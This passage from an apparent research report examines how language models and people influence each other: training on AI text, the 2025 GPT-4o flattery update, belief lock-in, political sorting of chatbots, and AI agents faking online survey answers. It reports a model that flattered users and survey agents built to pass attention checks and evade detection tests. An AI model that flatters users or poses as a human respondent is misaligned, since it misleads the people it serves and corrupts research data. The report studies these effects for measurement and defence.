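The human share can even shrink, as long as it does not shrink too fast. If it goes from a half to a third to a quarter and so on, the error still goes to zero. But if it halves every round, from a half to a quarter to an eighth, the error never falls below about 5.8 points.

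Correction takes much longer if the developer keeps all the old data. The table assumes that the first dataset is as large as each later addition and people write three quarters of every addition.

| Rounds of retraining | Error if only new data are used | Error if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 1 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 3.6 |

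If all data is kept, the error shrinks only as a power of the number of rounds, with the human share of each addition as the exponent. In this example, doubling the number of rounds eventually cuts the error by about 40%. If people wrote only a quarter of each addition, doubling the rounds would cut it by about 16%. The error shrinks slowly because the early texts, which overuse "death tax", stay in the pool, and new human text can only dilute them.

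Keeping old data protects rare content but slows the correction of a slant. Hardt's equations show only the second effect because they describe unlimited data, where no expression drops out by chance. Under his equations, a model trained entirely on its own output would not change, but Shumailov and colleagues show that with finite samples it would gradually lose variety.

Hardt's calculation and the accumulation result also rely on the fixed-population assumption. The human figure for "death tax" is 30% in the first round and must still be 30% in the tenth. If reading the model's output leads people to write "death tax" more often, new human text draws the next model towards a figure that the first model helped to raise. The evidence from speech already makes the assumption doubtful, at least for vocabulary.

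### What developers filter out

A developer could try to keep the human source of its training text unchanged by removing AI text or relying on old text. The companies behind the leading models publish few details about how they select their data, and most public knowledge of the process comes from open datasets and research papers.

*Recycling the Web* (2025) describes the filters used to build C4, an open dataset from 2020, which remove non-English pages, pages containing words from a list of "bad words", and repeated passages. Newer pipelines use trained classifiers to judge quality, often by how educational a page is, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). In one method, a language model grades a sample of pages, and a simpler program trained on those grades ranks the rest.

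None of these filters checks who wrote a page. Fluent, tidy AI text may do well on them, but *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) explains that standard filters also remove highly predictable text. That may catch some of the blandest AI writing. Grading by a language model could create its own performative feedback, because pages the model grades highly are more likely to end up in its successor's training data, even if people wrote them without a model's help.

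Developers also add model-written text on purpose. *Recycling the Web* has a language model rewrite pages that the filters rejected, so that they can be used as training data. Wei and colleagues cite Phi-3 and Orca, two Microsoft models trained on large amounts of other models' output. Developers control what goes into this data and can check it for slant or lack of variety, which is much harder with unlabelled AI text from the web.

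Filtering out the unlabelled text would help, but only partly. If a third of the pages contain AI text, a detector with the English error rates above would reduce the share to about an eighth. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that telling real from generated text remains a major challenge, and that few developers use watermarks, hidden statistical marks that would make their models' output easier to recognise. They propose changing training instead, so that the model ignores words it already predicts with high confidence. In their tests, this let models train on 2.3 times as much generated data before collapse began.

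A simple way to avoid AI writing is to use text collected before 2022, which contains almost none. Later models also cannot have influenced its authors. But a model trained only on such text would know nothing about later events and would sound more dated every year. Companies usually announce a cutoff date for a model's training data, but that date does not show how much of the data comes from each year. Without that information, outsiders cannot work out how quickly new human text would correct an error.

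Even a perfect filter for AI text would keep what people write themselves under a model's influence. In the autocomplete experiments, people who accepted none of the assistant's words still moved towards its position. If one of them later posted an opinion about standardised testing, the post would be human writing, and the filter would correctly keep it. A detector might wrongly flag someone who has picked up a chatbot's style, but it couldn't identify a model's influence on an opinion expressed in the person's own words.

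## What happens when models learn from the people they influence?

People write the text that models train on, and they also rate the models' answers. Ratings can affect a model sooner than web text does, because developers adjust a finished model much more often than they pretrain a new one. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. The update of 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes that this signal and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

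OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release. So users' ratings can noticeably change a deployed model, and a company can quickly undo the change once it notices. OpenAI did not report whether the flattery changed users' opinions or their later ratings. In a complete loop, a model would change people's judgements, developers would train the next model on those changed judgements, and that model would change people again.

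### A small bias in judging faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, built most of this kind of loop in the laboratory. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers trained an image classifier on the 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. Then 50 new people did the task, first alone and then with the classifier. In each trial with the classifier, they answered, saw its answer and could change theirs.

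| Stage | "More sad" answers |
|---|---|
| Correct share | 50% |
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Classifier trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, alone | 49.9% |
| New group with the classifier, average | 56.3% |
| New group with the classifier, last 50 of 300 trials | 61.4% |

The figures for the new group include only answers people gave before seeing the classifier's answer to the same faces, so they measure a change in judgement and not just copying.

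In one turn of the loop, the bias grew from 3.1 to 11.4 percentage points, almost four times as large. The classifier multiplied the first group's bias by five, and by the end the new group had adopted about three quarters of the classifier's bias. These ratios are hand calculations from the published averages. If every turn had the same effect, nearly everyone would soon answer "more sad".

To find out why the classifier amplified the bias, Glickman and Sharot trained it again on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". Nothing in the faces helps to predict a random label, so the classifier could get the most right by always answering "more sad", and it did. When they trained it on correct labels, switching just enough of them to create the same 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points. People's answers were right 63% of the time, which put them between these two sets of labels.

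Something similar can happen with a language model if it always gives the most probable answer. Opinions on a divided issue, much like the random labels, are hard to predict from the question alone, and even if only a narrow majority in the data holds a view, the model can give that view every time.

The bias did not grow when people took the classifier's place. A group that had watched the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and the people who then worked with that group's answers hardly changed their own (51.5% "more sad", compared with 50.6% when working alone). People revised their answer in 33% of disagreements with the classifier but only 11% of disagreements with another person. The label "AI" explains some of this difference. When the classifier was presented as a human participant, people's bias still grew, but they ended up choosing "more sad" 55.3% of the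 time instead of 61.4%.

In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and an algorithm overestimated it by 25 percentage points. People's estimates rose by about two points, so they adopted only 8% of the algorithm's bias. At that rate, even a classifier that multiplied people's bias by five would end up with less than half of the algorithm's original bias, and the loop would die out. In a follow-up where people saw only the biased algorithm and saw it for longer, their bias reached about five points. An accurate algorithm improved people's accuracy by a similar amount, although they believed it had influenced them much more than the biased one had.

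Glickman and Sharot also tested a widely used product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants saw some of these pictures for a second and a half at a time, then picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs of people of different races and sexes. They picked the white man 38% of the time, up from 32% before they saw the pictures. The share did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead.

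These experiments are the best evidence that people can adopt a bias that a program learned from other people. But the researchers never trained a second classifier on the new group's answers, so they tested only one turn of the feedback loop, and they didn't test how long the bias lasted. People partly corrected themselves when they worked alone. The first group answered "more sad" 57% of the time in the first quarter of the trials and 52% after that. A classifier trained on all the answers preserves a mistake that people were already correcting. A second classifier might amplify the bias further, or people's own corrections might weaken it.

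### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people and models confirm each other's beliefs over many rounds of feedback until a whole population holds a false belief with great confidence.

In the mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user regularly takes a new, imprecise measurement, so a user working alone would eventually find the right answer. Users also tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines these reports and announces the result to everyone. Users treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own reports.

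Suppose there are 100 users, each as confident as one measurement justifies. If the AI gives each report a weight of 0.11, its combined confidence is worth 11 measurements. If each user then gives the AI's announcement a weight of 0.11, the user's confidence rises by the equivalent of 1.21 measurements, without any new evidence. This echo of the user's original measurement grows by the same factor each round, so it counts as much as 6.7 new measurements after ten rounds and 45 after 20. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the echo outgrows them. With weights of 0.09, the factor is only 0.81 and the echo fades.

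Beliefs lock in if

(N − 1) × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the users' shared estimate always settles on the right value at or below this threshold, and practically never does above it. They call exceeding the threshold a relatively weak condition, since with 100 users it is met whenever both weights are above 0.1.

Whether having more users raises the risk of lock-in depends on how trust changes with the number of users, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. If the AI simply averages what users tell it, its trust in each of them is 1/(N − 1). In that case the number of users cancels out, so a hundred million users are no more at risk than a hundred, and beliefs lock in only if users trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The theorem also doesn't imply that the locked-in belief is far from the truth, since a thousand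 people who stop learning after their first few measurements may still agree on a number that is nearly right.

A user who knew that the AI had learned from people like them could allow for the double counting. Qiu and colleagues also mention outside forces that their model omits, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion. But their basic point about training seems sound. Developers usually treat human ratings as an independent standard, and those ratings become less independent as raters spend more time with language models.

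The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 agents held opinions taken from Reddit, for example on whether a shrinking population would be good for young people. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano played every agent and an "authority" that read all the opinions and announced a summary. The agents were told how much to trust the authority, and revised their opinions after each announcement. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 over 200 rounds.

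If the agents had only averaged their opinions, they would have ended up near the middle. The move to an extreme probably comes from the way GPT-4.1 Nano summarises and revises opinions, and people may not do this in the same way. A hundred copies of one model are also more alike than a hundred people, and these agents had no friends, newspapers or experiences of their own. The simulations show that such a loop can remove disagreement among language models, but are weak evidence about people.

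### Conversations before and after a new version

Qiu and colleagues looked for lock-in among real users by analysing WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered access to ChatGPT's models. It covers 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. The researchers extracted millions of concepts and arranged them in a tree that groups specific concepts under more general ones. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

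The main measure of diversity takes two random concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest group in a tree of concepts that contains both. Diversity is 1 if that group is the whole tree for every pair, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. The measure is logarithmic, so it falls slowly as the groups get smaller. In a tree of five million concepts, diversity is still 0.7 when the smallest group for every pair makes up 1% of the tree.

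Over the year, diversity on topics involving values fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Across all topics, it fell in both groups. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the large difference on values.

A steady trend can have many causes, so the researchers also checked whether the trend changed abruptly when the website switched to a new version of a model. Other influences, such as the growing popularity of chatbots, should change more smoothly. The main measure turned downwards at all three switches with available data. Most of the other measures did the same, but at one switch the variety of topics appeared to rise.

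The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for language, time and conversation length. All six estimates of the effect of new versions on diversity were negative, but only two were statistically significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030), and neither would pass a strict correction for running six tests. The p-value was 0.07 for the main measure and ranged from 0.35 to 0.98 for the other three. Qiu and colleagues call this moderate support for the hypothesis, which seems slightly overstated.

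Even a clear drop in diversity at each switch would not show that the new version had learned from its users. If a new version refused to write political satire, people who used to ask for it might give up, and their messages would then mention fewer political ideas. Diversity would fall abruptly among the same users, even if the developer had trained the new version without any user ratings. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the versions in WildChat learned from users, so the data can't distinguish this explanation from a feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues write that they are not yet certain why the drops occurred.

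The outcome is also an indirect measure of belief. Someone who asks only about the death penalty for a month may be changing their mind about it or writing an essay. WildChat contains what people typed into a chatbot, and the researchers had no survey of what those people thought.

### Separate audiences

The lock-in argument assumes that everybody uses the same AI. If liberals and conservatives choose different chatbots, each developer may learn mainly from one side, and the models may drift apart. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) calls this process the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

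People sort themselves by politics to some extent when they choose a chatbot. In a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude. The parties differed by 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 points in a later one, although the later task paid people for accurate answers. The sorting can be stronger when chatbots are deliberately slanted. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that 89% of liberals chose a left-leaning chatbot over a right-leaning one, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

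Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback to find out how a politically lopsided audience might change it. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. The researchers used the party differences in OpinionQA to decide which answers each simulated user would prefer. After training, both copies answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ a lot.

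| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

These are averages over five runs. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular among Democrats than the other copy's. Qwen's copies differed almost as often on policy areas the researchers had left out of training, but Mistral's slant carried over consistently only to questions about economics and welfare.

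The design probably makes the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. Few chatbots have an audience that is 90% from one party. Every simulated Democrat also preferred the available answer most popular among Democrats, so a view that 51% of Democrats hold could become the preference of every simulated one. The training was also fairly intensive. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. Some differences may be random, and the researchers did not train two copies on the same mix of users to measure how many. But chance can't easily explain why the average difference was always in the expected direction.

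In a smaller test, Törnberg and colleagues replaced part of each audience's feedback with feedback from the general public. This is one way for developers to pool feedback. The copies' disagreement fell steadily:

| Share of feedback from the general public | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The researchers ran each condition only once, on a very small version of Qwen, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. The direction of the result is unsurprising, since models that learn from the same public are likely to differ less. A company with a single chatbot and a broad audience already pools feedback this way without trying. Companies with different audiences would have to share data or agree on a common standard.

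### A simulated market for chatbots

The training experiments involve no repeated choice, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated a market with 5,000 users and four models. Each user and each model has a position from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Most users lie around −0.4 or +0.4, while the models start close to the centre. At every step, users choose a model, with a preference for those near their own position, and the models adjust:

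next position = position + 0.05 × (average of its users' feedback − position) − 0.01 × position.

The last term pulls every model back towards the centre, like the regularisation in Hardt's equations. If its audience stayed constant, a model would settle five sixths of the way from the centre to its users' average position.

In this market, a model that starts slightly to the right attracts somewhat more right-wing users, moves towards them, and then attracts even more. The models' final positions correlated at 0.97 with their initial ones, so small chance differences at the start largely decided which model served which side. Most of the divergence disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned feedback among users or gave all models the same pooled feedback.

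Whether the models move apart depends mainly on how sensitive users are to political fit. By a hand calculation from the equation, if a model is a small distance d to the right of the others, its users' average position is about 0.41 × sensitivity × d, where 0.41 is the average user's distance from the centre. The model moves further out if 0.05 × (0.41 × sensitivity − 1) is greater than 0.01, which requires a sensitivity above 2.9. The simulations mostly use a sensitivity of 4, which is above this threshold.

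The human experiment doesn't settle whether a realistic sensitivity is above or below the limit. A gap of 20 percentage points between the parties fits a sensitivity of 4 if people saw only a slight political difference between the models, but 2 if they saw a difference twice as large. The smaller gap in the first task fits a sensitivity of 1 or 2 under the same assumptions. Three of these four estimates are too low to make the models drift apart on their own, though user loyalty could help. In the companion experiment, 71% of people returned to a model they had preferred before, and adding such a habit to the simulation strengthened the divergence.

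The simulated users switch models but never change their political opinions, so the simulation can't show people becoming more extreme. Real users' opinions might shift towards the slant of a model they don't fully agree with, as happened in the autocomplete experiments. This would make the audiences more alike or less alike, depending on the slant. The simulated users also judge models on politics alone, not on price or quality. As the authors acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences between the trained copies and choose accordingly.

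The simulation gives every model a single position, but real models adapt to the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on survey questions with large party differences. Without any information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. A chatbot that agrees with everyone gives users less reason to switch. It could also give two people opposite answers, which a test without information about the user would miss.

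### The price of pooling

Pooling keeps models from drifting apart, but it also creates the single shared authority that Qiu and colleagues see as a danger. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a different mathematical model. Everyone starts with one piece of information, receives no further evidence, and listens to other people and to an AI. The AI keeps learning from people's current beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, and the question is whether the shared belief weights each person's original information fairly.

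Without an AI, a large, close-knit group can have too much influence because its members keep repeating one another's views. An AI can correct this by giving more weight to a neglected minority, but the right weight depends on who listens to whom and who uses the AI. If the developer doesn't know this exactly and updates the AI too quickly, practically no choice of weights is better than having no AI in every plausible society. Such weights do exist if updates are slow. A fast-updating AI mostly repeats what people already believe, including distortions it has helped create.

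Acemoglu and colleagues also find that several AIs, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, reliably improve learning. Replacing them with one general AI makes the shared belief worse on at least one topic. This is consistent with the pooling experiment, because Törnberg and colleagues measured how much models differ, not how accurate they are, and models that agree can still be wrong. Slower updates might reduce both problems, but they would also delay useful corrections.

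### When people come to like what they are shown

Ratings of political answers are one example of a general process in which people choose their favourites from a model's output and developers train the next model on the chosen texts. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, cite a 2024 result by Ferbach and colleagues that this curation gradually leads a single model to produce what people like most.

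Suppose a model writes half of its texts in a plain style and half in a flowery style. People see two texts at a time and, if the styles differ, choose the flowery one 60% of the time. After one round, 55% of the chosen texts are flowery. If each new model learns only from the texts chosen in the previous round, the flowery share reaches 89% after ten rounds and 99% after 20. A mild preference has almost eliminated the plain style, even though people still choose it 40% of the time when the styles differ. If half of every training set is fresh human writing with equal shares of both styles, the flowery share of the model's texts never rises above 55%.

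This calculation treats people's taste as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets taste move a little towards the model's average output after every round. Without outside data, the result can depend on the starting point. If the model already produces mostly one kind of output and people already favour it, that kind takes over completely, even if people with a different history would have preferred another. The researchers call this "winner lock-in". With enough outside data in every round, the model and people's taste always settle at an end point that doesn't depend on where they started.

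For users as choosy as those Wei and colleagues simulated, the proof guarantees this only if model-generated data makes up no more than about one part in ten billion of each training set. In their experiments, far less outside data was enough. They trained an image generator for 20 rounds with simulated users who initially liked pictures of aeroplanes. Without outside data, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When 90% of the data came from a balanced collection of real pictures, all the categories remained about equally common. The results were similar for users who initially liked cats.

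The experiment is better evidence for the effect of curation than for changing tastes. Preferences moved 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, or at most 18% over 20 rounds. Users who liked aeroplanes from the start would have produced nearly the same result if their taste had never changed. The outside data also stayed the same, as if the model had no influence on the people who supplied that data.

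Models that learn from one another can behave differently from a model that learns alone. Zhang and colleagues show that, among such models, more human curation of one model can weaken its fit with its own users' preferences, or even reverse the improvement from curation. The texts people choose affect a second model, and the first model then learns from the second model's output. Ratings that improve a chatbot in the short run could therefore make it worse after several generations, though the size of this effect in commercial chatbots is unknown.

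### Has anyone observed a complete loop?

So far nobody has. The studies cover different parts of it, and only some of them involve real people:

| Study | Model learns from people | Model changes people | Next model learns from the changed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | observed in a deployed product | not reported | not reported |
| Glickman and Sharot | observed, with real answers | observed in the laboratory | not tried |
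| Qiu and colleagues, WildChat | assumed | possible sign in users' messages | cannot be separated from other changes |
| Qiu and colleagues, simulations | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Törnberg and colleagues | real models, invented feedback | simulated users switch models but keep their opinions | simulated |
| Wei and colleagues | real models, simulated choices | simulated | simulated |

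Researchers could easily add the missing step in the laboratory by training a second classifier on the answers of people who had worked with the first. This would show whether the bias keeps growing in a task with faces. It would be weaker evidence about political opinion, because people have held their political views for years and hear from many sources besides one program.

In deployed products, the loop may also be too slow or too weak to notice. OpenAI needed three days to start undoing a change that annoyed its users, and a slant that people gradually come to share would produce fewer complaints. Ratings might even improve, since people would agree with the answers more often. Detecting such a change requires evidence of people's views from outside their conversations with the model, such as opinion polls that respondents answer themselves.

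## Can public opinion still be measured when people answer with the help of AI?

An opinion poll can show a change in people's views only if the answers are their own. Suppose pollsters repeat the gun question, on which about 60% of the public chose "a great deal" or "a fair amount". This time, a tenth of the respondents submit the answers of the OpinionQA model, which nearly always picks one of those two options. The poll then reports 64%. It would also report 64% if everybody had answered without AI but the model had already persuaded a tenth of the public to answer as it does. In both cases, the model's agreement score rises from 0.74 to 0.77. The answers alone can't show whether the rise is a societal effect or a measurement error.

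A held opinion is what a person thinks, and an expressed opinion is what others can infer from that person's answers or writing. Language models can change either one without changing the other. This causes problems for surveys and for research that infers opinions from text. It also matters for a newer method in which researchers ask a model to answer in place of the public.

### Chatbots and agents in online surveys

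Many researchers recruit respondents through websites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pay people small sums to fill in surveys. A respondent can paste the questions into a chatbot or leave the whole survey to an AI agent that operates a web browser.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for chatbot use in a survey of 250 Americans about drones and privacy. They recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected chatbot use by anyone who had copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. One person pasted an answer that included the words "Ask ChatGPT", from a ChatGPT pop-up, then deleted them before submitting. Suspected users also answered simple questions differently. When asked for the shape of a red ball, most wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while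 most other people wrote "round" or "circle".

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 tests for detecting AI agents, both on agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person. Some tests caught hardly any agents, and others wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people. Five worked well, including one that analyzed typing rhythm and one that hid instructions in transparent text that only a program would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of these five, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one.

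A third study, funded by Prolific, used Prolific's own detection tool on surveys from 13 companies. Retraction Watch describes the results in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

| Study | Sign of AI use | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin, data from 2025 | copying and pasting, or admission | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | failing any of five tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |
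| Prolific's study, 2026 | text that a person probably did not write | about 16% | under 1% |

The studies count different things, so their estimates need not agree. If the tests detect every agent, correcting Prolific's 6% for false alarms leaves about 4%. The true figure could be lower, because people at home may fail a test by looking things up, or higher, because the tests can miss people who write their own answers with a chatbot's help. Prolific has a financial interest in a low estimate, and outside researchers cannot check its tool.

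MTurk has the highest rate in all three studies, but chatbots may not be the main reason. Andrew Gordon, who led Prolific's study, told Retraction Watch that the flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests old-fashioned scripts. A researcher reports in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who filled in surveys for money. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

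### Can an agent pass as a person?

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent to answer surveys. It gives OpenAI's o4-mini an invented person's age, income, education and party, and keeps a record of earlier answers so that later ones stay consistent. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions that pollsters use to catch careless respondents. It nearly always declined tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

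Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The numbers are small because the race was close. A lead of one percentage point among 1,600 people is only 16 respondents.

But Westwood generated most of the test answers without the part of the agent that imitates typing and mouse movements, so the 99.8% doesn't show that the agent could pass a typing test. Zhang and colleagues gave commercial agents an extended version of Westwood's instructions, and their tests caught all of them when the agents worked without human help. They also invited experts to build agents that could avoid detection, and the tests caught all six agents whose designers didn't know the tests. A seventh designer, who knew the tests, built an agent that avoided detection,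 but it needed 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Westwood estimated a cost of five cents per survey. At present, cheap agents are fairly easy to catch, and the one that avoided detection costs more to run than it earns. That protects surveys against fraud for profit, but a government that wanted to distort a poll could easily afford $6 per completed survey.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks accounts and devices over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound. Westwood showed that agents can pass the usual checks but did not measure how many are in real polls.

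### Do the answers change?

Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey answered six of the nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions significantly differently from other respondents. For example, they were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less likely to support strict rules on data. When an open question asked how drone operators should handle their data, 11% of suspected AI users said it should be deleted, compared with 30% of other respondents. The suspected AI users' answers covered more themes but were more alike.

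The survey can't show that the models caused these differences, because it mostly compares MTurk respondents with Prolific respondents. By a hand calculation from the published percentages, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, while 145 of the other 153 respondents came from Prolific. Suspected users also did worse on a reading question that the leading chatbots answer correctly, so some of them probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions at random.

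Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed the detection tests and 1.04 among those who passed. Removing suspected AI responses lowered MTurk's average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average of people who took the survey in person. But removing these responses may also remove a real opinion, because people who let an AI take a survey for them probably do think it is acceptable.

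An agent can also distort an experiment without being told to. Westwood's agent took part in a well-known experiment on whether people support a military strike less if the target is a democracy. The agent usually guessed what the researchers expected to find, and its answers exaggerated the effect. Support was 9 percentage points lower for a democracy among people in an earlier study, but 34 points lower among the agent's invented respondents.

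### Can researchers prevent it?

Asking people not to use AI may help. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected use on Prolific was 8% without this request and zero with it, but that is a difference of only four people in groups of 50. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which up to 24% of people used a model despite such a request.

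Xu and Malkin also disabled copying and pasting for a group on MTurk. They estimate that at least 27.5% of this group still used a model, compared with 84% in the ordinary survey. But preventing people from using a chatbot doesn't make them want to answer carefully, and 29% of the group gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data.

### When the writing is more extreme than the writer

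Researchers have also spent more than a decade inferring public opinion from social media posts. This avoids the problem of paid respondents but assumes that people's posts reflect their views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Paul Röttger, who led IssueBench, and three colleagues tested whether this assumption holds when people write with AI.

Their experiments on writing involved 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in the UK. In the main one, 1,501 writers each gave their views on three political proposals by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and then chose the paragraph they preferred. Readers judged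 both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

Writers edited the AI's text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. In cases where writers did not prefer their own paragraph, AI still made them seem more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. These distortions shrank but did not disappear when the AI started from the writer's full paragraph.

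So expressed opinion can move away from held opinion even if people approve every word. If half of the people who post about politics started using such an assistant, and the effect was the same as in the experiment, the average post would seem more than two points more extreme, although nobody's opinion had changed. If this happened on both sides of an issue, the average position could stay the same while the public appeared more polarised. People would also seem more alike in confidence, because the AI raised the apparent confidence of hesitant writers by about 18 points and that of confident ones by less than 3.

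People's own paragraphs may have been too timid, and the AI's version may be closer to what they think. The study can't fully rule this out, because it measures distortion against those paragraphs. Just over half of those who preferred the AI's text said it reflected their opinion better, though reading it may have shifted their opinions towards it, as happened in the autocomplete experiments. But most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, so they probably either didn't notice that it had or accepted this in return for clearer writing.

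In a follow-up experiment, warning writers about these distortions did not make them edit more. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect either. Another method had the AI write several versions and chose the one with the least predicted distortion. This cut the increase in extremity by more than half, but writers preferred the AI's text in only 49% of cases, compared with 59% without the method. A company that wants people to like its writing tool therefore has little reason to adopt the method.

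The distorted texts can also change what other people think. Readers moved 1.4 points further towards the position of an AI-assisted paragraph than towards that of a human-written one. The difference was 2.9 points for the most distorted texts and almost zero for the least distorted. An analyst who mistakes exaggerated posts for a change of opinion may therefore turn out to be partly right once other people have read the posts.

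### Asking a model instead of the public

Some companies replace human respondents with a language model that answers as if it were a particular person, a method known as silicon sampling. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested this method on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. Wang gave two small models descriptions of real respondents, including their age, education, income and political orientation, and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own.

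When the description contained only sex, age and year of birth, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03, practically zero. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, but further details did not consistently improve it. The models' answers hardly matched those of individual respondents in any version of the test. Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries estimated a country's opinions more accurately than either model did. A model told that someone is Polish apparently answers with a general assumption about Poles, whatever else the description includes.

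Larger models may do better, but newer evidence is mixed. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and recommends using silicon samples "only with great caution". Accuracy also varies by question and subgroup. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* reports an error of about four percentage points for Donald Trump's approval rating among all Americans, more than ten points for subgroups, and poor results on unfamiliar questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it stands to gain from such findings, but Wang's study also found large differences between questions.

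How researchers prompt a model also affects how closely its answers match the public's. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 84 policy questions as members of various groups. When it answered as one person at a time, its answers varied far too little. When they asked it to estimate the distribution of a whole group's answers instead, the result was closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases.

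### Checking models against surveys that models have touched

Any test of synthetic respondents needs a human survey for comparison. The test can overstate the model's accuracy if that survey's results were in its training data. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they used a survey published in March 2023, while GPT-4o-mini's training data run to October 2023. The model may therefore have reproduced some of the results from its training data instead of predicting them.

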